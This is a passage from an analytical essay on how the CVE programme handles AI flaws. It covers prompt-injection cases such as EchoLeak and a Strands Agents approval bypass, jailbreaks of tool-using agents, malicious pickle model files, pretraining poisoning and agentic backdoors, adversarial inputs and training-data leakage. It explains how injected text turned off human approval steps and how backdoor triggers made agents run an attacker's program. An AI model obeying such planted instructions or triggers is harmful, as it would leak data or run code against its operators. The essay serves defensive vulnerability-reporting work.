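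Aim Security reported the flaw privately and called it EchoLeak. Microsoft reserved CVE-2025-32711 in April, fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and published the record on 11 June, the day Aim Security made its research public. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence of malicious use. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection leading to data theft from a production system. That may overstate its novelty, because four months earlier GitLab had published CVE-2024-3303, which CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page lists as a flaw that let an attacker extract a private issue by prompt injection.

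The attack on Copilot got past Microsoft's classifier for recognising injected instructions, its filter for removing outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser policy that restricted where the page could load content from. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) traces this kind of leak to a combination of sensitive data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Copilot had to handle sensitive data and untrusted email to be useful, so the filter and the browser policy were meant to restrict outside communication.

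It is less clear what Microsoft changed. In its advisory, as copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft tells customers that it has fully mitigated the flaw, that they need do nothing, and that the CVE exists to "provide further transparency". Reddy and Gujral mention two changes: removing certain links and embedded images from incoming content, and, reportedly, adding options to keep Copilot from drawing on messages from outside the organisation in certain contexts. Both would change the application without making the model any better at recognising whose instructions to follow.

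The record's wording suggests that the ID names the model's susceptibility rather than a missing control. Its one-sentence description, reproduced in GCVE (2025), attributes the disclosure to "Ai command injection in M365 Copilot" and mentions no email, filter or browser policy. The record gives no version and carries the tag for products that exist only as hosted services. Its assigned weakness type is a general one for injection, which covers failure to neutralise "special elements". A quotation mark is such an element in SQL, but in a prompt any ordinary sentence might be one.

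Microsoft's later practice suggests the other answer. In June 2026 it published CVE-2026-42824 under the same title as EchoLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). If the EchoLeak ID had stood for the susceptibility of Copilot's model to injection, a second injection flaw in Copilot would arguably have been a duplicate. Two IDs make more sense if each stands for a particular way of getting data out. But an outsider can barely tell the two flaws apart. Microsoft calls the newer one "command injection" without saying whether a prompt was involved, and the main visible differences are that the newer attack needs some action by the user and has a severity score of 6.5 instead of 9.3.

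### The consent check in Strands Agents Tools

Amazon's Strands Agents is a free software kit for building agents, and a companion package supplies ready-made tools, including one that runs Python code on the machine that hosts the agent. Because such code could do almost anything, the tool asks the operator for approval before running it. Operators who want an agent to run unattended can turn off this approval step.

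AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026), published on 25 August, describes a way around this check. A crafted prompt could get the model to pass the "do not ask" setting to the Python tool through a separate tool that bundles several calls together. The code would then run without anyone approving it. Amazon gave the flaw a severity score of 9.2.

From version 0.8.5, the Python tool reads that setting only from the environment in which the operator starts the agent, so a request from the model can no longer change it. For people who cannot upgrade yet, AWS recommends removing one of the two tools, keeping the Python tool away from agents that read untrusted content, and running the agent in isolation with few privileges.

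This ID refers to a missing control. Amazon did not change any model, so a model that followed instructions in hostile text before the update will presumably still follow them, but it can no longer switch off the approval step this way. The fix has a version number, so a scanner can find vulnerable installations much as it finds old copies of Log4j. Amazon's description attributes the flaw to "improper neutralization of input used for LLM prompting", but the repair changes who is allowed to set an option and leaves the input unchanged.

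Amazon had been repairing related flaws in the same package for several weeks:

- AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026), from 31 July, concerns a tool that fetches web addresses. Operators could restrict a password or other credential to approved sites, but the model could control a proxy setting, which determines the route a request takes. Amazon filed this as incorrect authorisation.
- AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026), from 3 August, concerns the tool that runs operating-system commands. It had an approval step too, and the model could turn it off directly. Amazon fixed it in version 0.8.0 and named indirect prompt injection as a possible route.
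- The memory flaw, CVE-2026-19111, followed on 6 August.

In all four cases, the model could set something that only the operator or the surrounding program should have controlled. Amazon assigned a CVE ID for each missing control. If it had treated the model's susceptibility to prompt injection as the vulnerability, it would have had only one flaw to record and could not have named a version that fixed it.

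### Is prompt injection a vulnerability at all?

The argument against giving prompt injection its own CVE record is that the term names a technique or a class of weakness, while the CVE List is for specific instances. NVIDIA applies the same reasoning to jailbreaks, which it groups with doctored stop signs. David C's analysis strengthens the argument by suggesting that models' tendency to follow hostile instructions may never go away. A record of that tendency would then apply to nearly every product that contains a language model, and it could stay open indefinitely.

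But the best reply to him draws on his own definition of prompt injection, in which the mistake is something developers do. They put strangers' text into the same prompt as their own commands, and then rely on the answer "as if there were a robust boundary" between the two. Each such mistake is made in a particular application, which has certain files within reach and a certain way for data to leave, so it is possible to list what an outsider could obtain before and after a repair. GCVE's copy of the GitLab record lists three repaired versions, one for each release series that GitLab was maintaining, which would be difficult if the flaw were a property of all language models.

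The reply works best where ordinary code enforces the repair. Version 0.8.5 of Amazon's package will not accept the "do not ask" setting as part of a request from the model, however an attacker words the prompt. A new filter or a retrained model offers no such assurance, because another wording may succeed. So a CNA can ask whether the fix would hold whatever the attacker wrote. If it would, the record should name the missing control, and the fixed version can be read as it would be for other software. Otherwise, the record is closer to describing the model's susceptibility, and "fixed" may mean only that the reported attack stopped working, which is itself hard to establish when an attack succeeds only some of the time.

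This test helps decide what a record should contain, but not whether the flaw deserves an ID, since the programme's rules don't require a fix. The Amazon records would meet even NVIDIA's stricter requirement that the weakness be fixable.

One difficulty with treating each exposure as a separate flaw is that customers may overestimate what the updates fix. An agent with dozens of tools has many possible exposures, and the updates close only the known routes to damage. Hostile documents will still mislead the agent as easily as before, but a customer who has installed every update may believe it is now safe from prompt injection.

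It can also be hard to decide which product is vulnerable. Context7 supplies programming documentation to AI coding agents. In CVE-2026-75130, an attacker could plant text in its custom-instructions feature. An agent that made a routine request for documentation would receive the text and might send off the user's credentials or delete files. The security company VulnCheck assigned the ID to Context7, up to version 2.1.2, and the record names no other product. This is reasonable, since Context7 passed on the attacker's text as instructions. But someone else had built the agent and allowed it to delete files. An approval step in the agent would also have limited the damage, and would have helped against hostile text from other sources.

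At the CVE Board's October 2025 meeting, participants proposed adding case studies to the CVE Program's website to show how CNAs had decided particular assignments, and the idea had broad support. A case study comparing EchoLeak with the Strands flaw would probably help a CNA more than another definition of prompt injection.

### A jailbreak of a model that controls tools

A jailbreak may cross a security boundary if it leads to a forbidden action, but not if it only produces a forbidden answer. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate warns that both jailbreaks and prompt injections can trick agents into unauthorised actions. It also gives an example that involves little trickery. A company has an agent that installs security updates and can write to almost any file. When an employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, the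 agent does both.

The employee did not have permission to delete those logs himself, so using the agent to delete them is a security violation, even though he typed the request openly and no untrusted document was involved. Whether the case warrants a CVE ID depends on why the agent could delete them. If a supplier sells an agent that never checks who is asking, the missing check is a flaw in a public product and can receive a CVE ID. If the product can check but the company gave the agent too much access, the company needs to correct its configuration, and no CVE ID is warranted.

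Suppose a user runs an agent on his own computer, under his own account, and a jailbreak makes it delete a file it had refused to delete. He could have deleted the file by hand, so the refusal, though perhaps sensible, did not protect anything from him. The answer changes again if the agent runs on the supplier's servers and the jailbreak lets him read another customer's files. It would then be right to assign an ID for the failed separation between customers, with the jailbreak as only the means of exploiting it.

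These cases suggest comparing what a person can do through the agent with what they could do without it. A CVE ID makes sense if the agent gives them data or powers that somebody meant to keep from them. This comparison leaves out the harm done when a user jailbreaks an agent and has it attack a stranger's website. The agent makes the user a more capable attacker, as many hacking tools do, but the flaw that lets them in is in the website. Somebody should record such an incident, but a CVE Record for the agent would not identify what the website's owner needs to repair.

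### A partial filter that an attacker later bypasses

The programme excludes bypasses of "inherently imperfect" defences, except where the implementation has a specific flaw. EchoLeak shows why a CNA has to look at each defence separately. Microsoft's classifier used an email's wording to estimate whether it contained an attack. Such a classifier will always miss some attacks, and David C warns in particular against blocking known bad phrases, because attackers have infinitely many ways to rephrase them. The classifier's failure alone would probably not justify an ID. The link filter had the simpler task of removing outside links from answers, but it missed one of the standard ways to write them. That is a specific flaw in the implementation, and Microsoft could correct it without solving prompt injection. The risk that confidential data could leave the company was a better reason to assign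 an ID than the failure of either defence.

VulnCheck's record for CVE-2026-77931 describes a flaw in MoviePilot, an open-source media manager. Hostile text on a web page or in a torrent's metadata could lead the model to run commands on the user's machine. The program was supposed to block a list of dangerous commands, but it let the model give the confirmation that should have come from a person. An attacker therefore did not have to find a dangerous command missing from the list. The flaw is close to the one in Strands.

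A supplier may repair an injection flaw only by adding a filter, publish a record that lists a fixed version, and then learn that a new wording gets through. It would be misleading to call this a mere bypass of an imperfect defence and assign no ID, because the filter was the whole repair and outsiders can reach the same data as before. The CNA should at least correct the fixed version in the original record. A new ID might serve customers better, since many of them will have closed the old alert when they installed the update. If the supplier had also removed the assistant's access to the data, the bypass would expose nothing and would not need an ID.

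## Poisoned data, tampered models and adversarial inputs

Prompt injection attacks a finished model through its input text. Attackers can also tamper with a model's file or its training data, and some attacks exploit what ordinary training leaves in the weights. A CVE Record is easiest to write when the fault is in a program with numbered releases, such as one that runs hostile code hidden in a model file. It is hardest to write when the fault comes from how machine learning works, as it often does when an attacker copies a model or recovers its training data.

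### Model files that run code

A program saves a trained model by serialising it, which means turning the objects in memory into a sequence of bytes. Deserialisation rebuilds the objects from those bytes. Much AI software uses pickle, a serialisation format built into the Python programming language. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding objects. These instructions can call Python functions, including ones that run commands on the computer. If an attacker puts such a call in a model file, the command runs as soon as someone loads the file, before the model has processed any input.

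PyTorch, a free framework for building and running models, uses pickle to save them. Its loading function has a setting, `weights_only=True`, that should accept the numerical weights and refuse anything that could run code. In 2025 Ji'an Zhou reported that a hostile file could run code even with this setting on. Zhou points out in the advisory, which OSV reproduces as *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), that people use the setting because they know loading a file without it is unsafe.

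The code-hosting company GitHub assigned the flaw the ID CVE-2025-32434. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists version 2.5.1 and earlier as affected and version 2.6.0 as fixed. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3, and its weakness type is deserialization of untrusted data. The faulty component is the loader, and the record's advice is to upgrade it. Ultralytics, whose image-recognition software runs on PyTorch, repeated that advice in its *Community Notice* and told users to load weights only from trusted sources.

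Whether a hostile file is evidence of a vulnerability depends on the setting. PyTorch's *Security Policy*, in the copy distributed with version 2.6.0, warns that models are programs and that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. If someone loads a stranger's file with the setting off and loses control of her computer, PyTorch has behaved as documented, but with the setting on she had reason to expect protection, because the policy called that option secure "to our knowledge". PyTorch fixed the flaw even though the policy, read literally, excludes this case too, since it says that no topic in that section counts as a vulnerability.

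In January 2026 the setting failed again. PyTorch did not properly check some of a file's instructions, or whether the declared size of its stored data matched the actual size, so a crafted file could corrupt memory and possibly run code. Zhou found this flaw too. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) gives 2.10.0 as the fixed version, and GCVE's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) links to a new ID, CVE-2026-24747. People who had upgraded to 2.6.0 the year before could tell from the new ID that they had to upgrade again.

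Even this straightforward case has a cataloguing error. OSV's entry for the 2026 flaw names the affected package as "pytorch" on PyPI, Python's public package index, and lists only releases 0.1.2 and 1.0.2. People install the framework from PyPI as "torch", so a scanner that relied on this entry alone would probably miss the flaw.

Users can also avoid the problem by changing the file format. PyTorch recommends safetensors as the safest choice, although it supports fewer features than pickle. NVIDIA argues that any CVE ID should be assigned to the framework, because changing the format or framework removes the risk.

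A malicious model file needs different treatment from a faulty loader. The Hacker News described models shared on Hugging Face that connected to a fixed internet address and gave whoever controlled that address a command line on the victim's computer. The models appeared to be proofs of concept rather than part of an active attack. An administrator who finds such a file should delete it, because there is no repaired version to install.

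Picklescan is a free tool that searches pickle files for suspicious calls before anyone loads them. The Hacker News' *Picklescan Bugs Allow Malicious PyTorch Models to Evade Scans and Execute Code* (2025) reported three critical flaws that let malicious models evade its scans. As with Copilot's link filter, a specific mistake in the scanner's code can receive a CVE ID, and users can install a corrected release.

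### Poisoned data and backdoored weights

A user can remove hostile code from a model file by extracting the weights into a safer format, but this doesn't remove poisoning, which affects the weights themselves. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the model's output closer to the examples. If enough examples pair a certain phrase with a certain response, the model learns that pairing along with everything else, and nobody can simply find it in the file and delete it.

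An attacker might plant documents in a public dataset. The maintainer can remove them and publish a clean release, so a record could list the contaminated releases and include advice to retrain. This helps developers, who know what they trained on, but a person using a chatbot may have no way to find out whether its supplier used that dataset. If the attacker spreads the documents across ordinary websites, there may be no single dataset to list.

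An attacker might instead distribute a model file with a backdoor in its weights. The faulty component is then easy to identify, and users would learn from a vulnerability record that they should replace the file.

A developer can also collect bad data by accident. A coding model trained on old forum answers may recommend an outdated way to store passwords, although nobody planted that advice. If a programmer follows it, an attacker can exploit her program, and a CVE ID for that program would help its users identify what to update.

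Earlier researchers assumed that to poison the text on which a language model is first trained, an attacker must control a fixed share of it, which would make larger models harder to poison because they are trained on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (numerical weights). The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

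The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Further training of finished models showed the same pattern. Whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with harmful requests after a trigger depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

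Gibberish output is easy to measure but of limited use to an attacker. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor learned from raw text would survive a model's later training to become an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this with a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by issuing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program when it encountered a certain kind of file path.

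The researchers gave the agents each test request 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the attacker's command at least once. By this measure, the attack succeeded for 92.7% of requests with the largest agent and 13.1% with the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the attack succeeded for only 10.5% of requests with the largest agent. Without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of runs. The poisoning didn't show up in standard tests of ability either, where the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and a clean one 58.3%.

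A share of 0.1% is about 100 million tokens, while the 250 documents in the earlier experiment came to about 420,000. Some attacks still succeeded when Hu and colleagues reduced the share to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, although each of these results comes from a single training run. An attacker may also be able to poison 0.1% of a dataset. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would contaminate about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset.

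These experiments support treating a planted backdoor as a discrete flaw, because it belongs to particular weights and someone who knows the trigger can demonstrate it, though perhaps not on every attempt. The clean models in the agent experiment never issued the attacker's command. But a supplier's usual tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, so a CNA may have nothing to record until somebody discovers the trigger. Repair is also uncertain. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training gradually weakened one type of backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison, while the backdoor in the agents largely survived clean training. Users who want to be sure a backdoor is gone need weights trained without the poisoned data.

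Accidental contamination is less clear-cut. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training data of language models on purpose, but they measured general damage rather than a planted behaviour. Their measure was perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting text. If ε is the corrupted share of the data and Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, their results roughly follow

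Δ ≈ Cε^a

where C and a depend on the model and on how far training has progressed. The damage grows gradually from zero, so there is no natural threshold at which a model becomes "affected". Halder and colleagues prove that under certain smoothness conditions *a* would generally be 2, so that halving the corrupted share would cut the damage to about a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. A record listing every model trained on a contaminated dataset could therefore include some that had barely changed and others that were much worse, without helping users tell them apart.

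#### Malware or a vulnerable product?

NVIDIA makes its exception for deliberate poisoning because poisoned weights are a "discrete, trackable artifact", although it often prefers to check where data and files came from. Others would say that a backdoored model is malware or the result of a supply-chain incident, and does not belong in a catalogue of vulnerabilities. According to Palo Alto Networks, the CVE Program has historically excluded backdoored models and poisoned datasets because it deals with vulnerabilities rather than malicious components. The company considers this exclusion a blind spot.

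The programme has accepted at least some malicious code, though. In 2024 Red Hat assigned CVE-2024-3094 to a backdoor planted in XZ Utils, a compression package for Linux and similar systems. XZ Utils was a legitimate product, and its users needed to know which releases to remove. Users of a supplier's official model would need the same information if it contained a backdoor. A model that an attacker uploads under an invented name to trick people is closer to ordinary malware.

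Threat intelligence may work better than a CVE Record for such uploads. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) propose collecting indicators of compromise for AI systems. These are signs of an attack, such as the digital fingerprint of a known malicious file, that a security tool can look for on a company's computers. An exact fingerprint stops matching once somebody trains the model a little further, so defenders would also need a way to recognise altered copies. Krawczyk and colleagues discuss ways to measure how similar a new artefact is to a known malicious one.

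In the scenario that Hu and colleagues tested, an honest developer trains a model on text that a stranger has posted online. Checking the file's origin would not have helped users, because the finished model would carry the developer's genuine signature. Screening the training data might catch the poison, but users can't do that themselves. Once somebody discovers the backdoor, users need to know which release contains it and that they should stop using that release. They can learn both from a CVE Record. NVIDIA's exception is therefore reasonable for a legitimate model whose supplier did not know about the backdoor, but it is much harder to justify for a file that somebody made to deceive people.

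### Adversarial inputs

An attacker can use an adversarial input without tampering with the model. Training adjusts a model's weights to keep the average error low over a large set of examples. The model can still make serious errors on unusual inputs, and an attacker can search for those inputs.

On 19 March 2020, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published note VU#425163, which attributes this problem to gradient descent itself rather than to any particular neural network. According to the note, an attacker can change an input by less than some amount ε so that a trained network gives it a different label of the attacker's choice.

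The note calls ε "arbitrary", which is too strong if it means that any change, however small, is enough to change the label. A typical network's scores vary continuously with its input, so unless two labels are tied, the label stays the same within some small region around x. In practice, an attacker has to leave that region without making a change that people would notice or that would spoil the attack. Whether this is possible, and how much work it takes, varies between models. The attacks that CERT/CC knew of took from seconds to weeks on ordinary computers.

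CERT/CC gave examples from different kinds of products. Attackers could make a speech-recognition system transcribe a recording as words they chose, or use specially made glasses to make a face-recognition system identify the wearer as someone else. In March 2019, researchers made a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes by putting stickers on the road of a closed course.

CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, which adds altered inputs to the training examples, and testing against known attacks. This makes an attack considerably harder but does not guarantee safety, so the model should have other safeguards too. Cleaning up inputs or hiding the information used to search for errors does not work against attackers who expect those defences. CERT/CC did not notify or list any suppliers because the note describes no specific product. The note displays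 a severity score of 0, but every component of the score is blank, so the zero doesn't mean the problem is harmless.

Eleven days later, MITRE published CVE-2019-20634, which concerns a single product, Proofpoint Email Protection. The attack was presented in a talk at the 2019 DerbyCon security conference. The product added spam scores to an email's headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. An outsider would not normally see these scores, but if she wrote to an address that did not exist, the customer's mail server might return the message with the scores still attached.

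By repeating this with many messages, she could collect pairs of texts and scores and train her own model to predict the scores. She could then experiment on her model to find wording that the real filter would probably score highly. The filter labelled an email as spam if its overall score was too low, according to the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2023), which lists the case as an adversarial example.

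Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputed how well this would work, because the company updated its spam rules every five minutes and most customers also used a newer engine that adapted to each recipient. It added that the copied score was an intermediate value that the product did not use directly to block spam, and that the engine in question did not look for malware. Still, Proofpoint accepted that all versions of Email Protection were affected. It said customers could change their settings to reject mail to nonexistent addresses before it reached a server that would return it, and to stop adding the scores to headers.

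The catalogue entries describe this attack awkwardly. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* names the product in its description but has "n/a" in the structured fields for supplier, product and version. The description gives the affected period as "through 2019-09-08", which seems to be the date of the talk rather than of a fix. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) files the flaw under "Incorrect Comparison", a label that gives little indication of leaked scores. The severity score in MITRE's record is 3.7, based on a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity. It therefore counts what the attacker learns about the filter, but not the malicious email that the filter lets through.

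A mail administrator would still get more from the CVE Record than from CERT/CC's note, because the record names a product she may be running and links to Proofpoint's two remedies, which she could apply that day. The note would be more useful to an engineer deciding whether a face-recognition system should be able to unlock a door by itself. Its advice to him would be to test the system against known attacks and add another safeguard, whichever supplier he buys from. He could follow that advice without knowing whether the warning applied to his system, which would be hard to find out because suppliers tend not to disclose which algorithms they use.

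Neither publication describes a way to make a classifier immune. Changing Proofpoint's settings removes an easy way to study the filter, but attackers can still reword their emails. The case fits NVIDIA's view well, because the clearest mistake was in the application that exposed the scores. Under the current rules, a CNA could probably still assign an ID for that exposure. It would have good reason to refuse a report that showed only how to word a spam email to get past the filter, because a spam filter is an inherently imperfect defence.

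A report that one model of car misreads a stop sign with a particular sticker is harder to classify. It identifies a product and describes a dangerous result, and the supplier could train the car's AI model to recognise that sticker. But another sticker might still fool the car, so the update would offer limited assurance. Whether the car has a vulnerability depends on whether a wrong answer counts as a loss of integrity, which is unsettled. If a CNA assigns an ID, the record should list the attacks the supplier tested, so that customers do not assume the update stops all such attacks.

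### Copied models and leaked training data

Proofpoint's filter revealed its scores to outsiders who had no reason to see them. Model extraction is often less clearly a breach. A customer might pay a translation service to translate a million sentences, then train a cheaper model on the results. This may break the terms of use and lose the supplier business, but the customer receives only the translations the supplier meant to sell, so it is hard to identify any secret that the service failed to protect.

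A missing limit on queries is a weak basis for a CVE ID, since no particular number of queries separates normal use from copying the model. Returning too much detail, however, can be a specific mistake that a researcher can demonstrate and the supplier can fix. For example, a supplier might promise to return only the final answer but forget to remove an option that also returns the logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible answers before one is chosen.

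The case for a CVE ID is even stronger when an attacker recovers some of the model's weights. Suppliers of hosted models often keep the weights secret, so extracting them through the service is similar to reading a protected file. NVIDIA would still attribute the flaw to the service, but a CNA could agree and assign the ID to the service. This doesn't apply if the supplier has published the weights, because anyone can download them.

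Training-data leakage exposes private information about the people whose data a model learned from. *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a conference talk by Pearce and Severi (2021), explains that this happens because trained models, unlike algorithms alone, contain information from their training data. In a reconstruction attack, an attacker gets the model to reproduce material it has memorised. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a certain record was in the training data, for example because the model is unusually confident about it. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with HIV, learning that a man's record was in the training data would reveal his diagnosis.

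NVIDIA says the surrounding system should limit such leaks, for instance by monitoring queries or using differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much any one person's record can affect the result. When developers use differential privacy in training, it changes the model's weights, so the fix requires a new model rather than a change to the application. Nobody can monitor the queries of someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

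PyTorch's policy warns that people may be able to recover sensitive data from published weights, especially if a model overfits its training data, but it does not treat this as a flaw in PyTorch. That is fair, since the training data does not come from the framework. If someone extracts private records from a downloaded model using a framework that works correctly, the published model is the only product left to which a CVE ID could be assigned.

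A CNA could ask whether the finder can obtain specific information that somebody was supposed to keep private. If a named model, given part of an internal document, completes it with a working password, it has breached confidentiality. The password's owner can limit the harm by changing it, even if copies of the model still circulate. A finder might instead report that a model is slightly more confident about its training examples than about new ones. Many models share this tendency, so it belongs in the CWE list unless the finder can show that it exposes someone.

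Membership inference can fall between these cases because it produces a guess. An attacker who identifies the clinic's patients with near certainty has breached their privacy, while one who does little better than chance has not. The CVE rules set no minimum accuracy, so a CNA would have to weigh how reliable the guesses are against how sensitive the information is.

Publishing a record could also make a leak worse by drawing attention to it. A supplier can block a revealing prompt on its own servers, but it cannot recall model files that people have downloaded. A CVE Record does not have to include the prompt that extracts the data, so the CNA can identify the model and the kind of information at risk, and give the people concerned time to change passwords or take other precautions.

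### Likely treatment of each attack

The last column of the table is an estimate based on the current rules and earlier cases, and individual CNAs may decide differently.

| Attack | Faulty component | How discrete is the flaw? | Available fix | Likely treatment under current CVE practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model file runs code despite a safe-loading setting | Framework that loads the file | Very: it affects numbered releases | Upgrade the framework | ID for the framework |
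| An attacker uploads a malicious model to deceive users | The uploaded file | Very, once somebody has found the file | Delete the file and block known copies | Usually no ID; treated as malware |
| An attacker poisons a public dataset | Dataset, and models trained on it | Moderately, if the dataset has numbered releases | Clean the dataset and retrain the models | Uncertain, because a dataset may not count as a product |
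| A legitimate supplier's model contains a planted backdoor | Model weights | Very, once somebody knows the trigger | Replace the model | ID possible, but disputed |
| A model learns bad data by accident | Training data and model weights | Slightly: damage varies between models | Retrain the model | Usually no ID unless an attacker can exploit the result |
| An altered input fools a classifier | Model weights and training method | Slightly: other inputs may also work | Adversarial training and independent safeguards | Disputed for a specific product; the general weakness fits a CWE entry |
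| An application exposes scores that help attackers fool its model | Application | Very: the exposure is specific | Hide the scores | ID for the application |
| A customer copies a model through ordinary queries | Service's access limits, if anything | Slightly: copying resembles normal use | Limit queries and monitor use | Usually no ID |
| An attacker recovers secret weights through a service | Service that exposes too much detail | Fairly, if the finder can demonstrate it | Reduce the detail in the output | ID for the service is plausible |
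| A model reveals specific private data | Model weights, and the service if there is one | Fairly, if the finder can demonstrate it | Filter a hosted service, retrain the model and change leaked passwords | ID plausible, but disputed for the model itself |
| A model shows a general tendency to memorise data | Model weights and training method | Slightly: many models share it | Train with differential privacy | Usually no ID; the tendency fits a CWE entry |

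## Reproducing a flaw that appears only some of the time, and testing the fix

With ordinary software, a maintainer can often run one input to confirm a bug, change the code, and run the same input again to test the fix. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) describes 53 reports its team submitted of bugs that AI had helped to find. Each report gave the tested version, the affected component, a minimal input that triggered the bug, the commands to build and run the program, and the resulting error trace. Maintainers accepted 37 reports, rejected two and had not yet given a clear verdict on the other 14. A language model may show a flaw on only some runs of the same input, so a single run without the flaw doesn't disprove the report or, after a change, show that the fix works.

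### Why the same prompt gives different results

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the application usually picks one at random, favouring high scores. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose an attack on an email assistant depends on a single choice between two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a command to send a file. If the refusal token scores 3 points higher, the attack succeeds 4.7% of the time at a temperature of 1, but 0.25% of the time at 0.5. A supplier that tested at 0.5 would have a 22% chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once in 100 trials. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the higher-scoring token, so the attack would never succeed.

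The result also depends on parts of the prompt that the finder may not be able to see, such as retrieved documents and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions).

The supplier may also have changed a hosted model without notice since the finder tested it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *FLARE-AI* that a flaw may no longer be reproducible once the supplier has dealt with it. If a prompt worked on Monday and fails on Thursday, the supplier may have fixed the flaw, replaced the model for some other reason or changed nothing. The flaw could return with the next model.

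Engineers also cannot confirm a fix by reading the model. According to CERT/CC, suppliers tend to start a fix by isolating the vulnerability in the code, then change the code and test the change. A reviewer can read the changed code and work out how it handles untested inputs. Nobody can yet review a change to a model in the same way, because its behaviour comes from billions of weights. Engineers can still review a repair made in the surrounding application, such as Amazon's change to the approval step in Strands.

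### What a report should contain

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and public databases. Developers told them they need to know the model, its version, how the finder reached it (through a website or another company's product, for example) and the finder's location, which matters for local laws, to fix a flaw. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Finders prefer short forms, while the people who receive reports want detail. Longpre and colleagues' own reporting system, FLARE-AI, has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and asks some questions only when earlier answers make them relevant.

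A flaw that appears only some of the time also needs figures. If a finder discovers that hidden text in an email can make an assistant forward a confidential file, her report should give:

- **Model and date:** the exact model identifier, if the service shows one, and the time of each test, so that the supplier can find the requests in its logs.
- **Settings:** the temperature if she can see it, any special modes, the tools the assistant could use and the type of account.
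- **Full context:** the email, her request, the other messages in the inbox and as much of the system prompt as she knows.
- **Trials:** 50, each in a new conversation.
- **Successes:** 7.
- **How she judged success:** a trial counted only if the file arrived in an outside mailbox that she controlled.

Seven successes in 50 trials is a rate of 14%, but with so few trials the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 27%. If the supplier tries the attack 20 times and it always fails, that does not refute her, because this would happen 29% of the time at a true rate of 6%. She should also count only trials run after she settled on the final wording. If she tried hundreds of emails and reported the early results of the most successful one, the rate would probably be too high.

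How a finder judges success matters because models invent things. A chatbot that "reveals" another customer's password may have made it up. The finder can avoid this doubt by planting a unique false password in a second test account and checking whether the model repeats it. Having another model judge the answers is less safe. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that automated judges can be fooled, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

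The CVE Program requires "reasonable evidence" but sets no minimum success rate. That seems right, because one well-documented success is enough to show that a file can leave the company. Customers can use the rate to judge how much to worry, but how it should affect the severity score is a separate question. However, a CNA may have only the finder's screenshots as evidence, and a single screenshot is easy to fake.

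The CVE Program's minutes describe the catalogue as "attestation based", meaning it relies on what CNAs and others vouch for. In October 2025, Board members discussed a growing number of poor or unconfirmed reports. Their ideas included encouraging stronger evidence where practical and showing whether anyone had validated a flaw, separately from the existing "disputed" tag. A separate validation label would suit AI flaws well. If a flaw appears in 5% of attempts, a supplier who tries ten times will fail to reproduce it about 60% of the time, so that failure is a poor reason to call the record disputed.

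The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets a stricter standard. AI companies that join as CNAs must provide "reproducible evidence" and have a human validate it. The pilot is for vulnerabilities that AI discovers, which are mostly ordinary bugs. To apply the same standard to flaws in models, the programme would have to define what counts as reproducing one. A sensible definition is that another person using the same model, settings and context should get a similar success rate, though not the same result every time. If the supplier has already withdrawn the model, the supplier's logs may be the best evidence left.

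Researchers can meet a statistical standard when they report flaws. At DEF CON 32, a security conference, participants in the Generative Red Team 2 event received documents describing a model's intended use and wrote statistically valid reports, according to Longpre and colleagues. An independent panel settled disputes.

### What a hundred clean trials prove

Now suppose the supplier makes a change and runs the attack 100 times without a single success. If each trial succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 100 failures is (1 − p)^100. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

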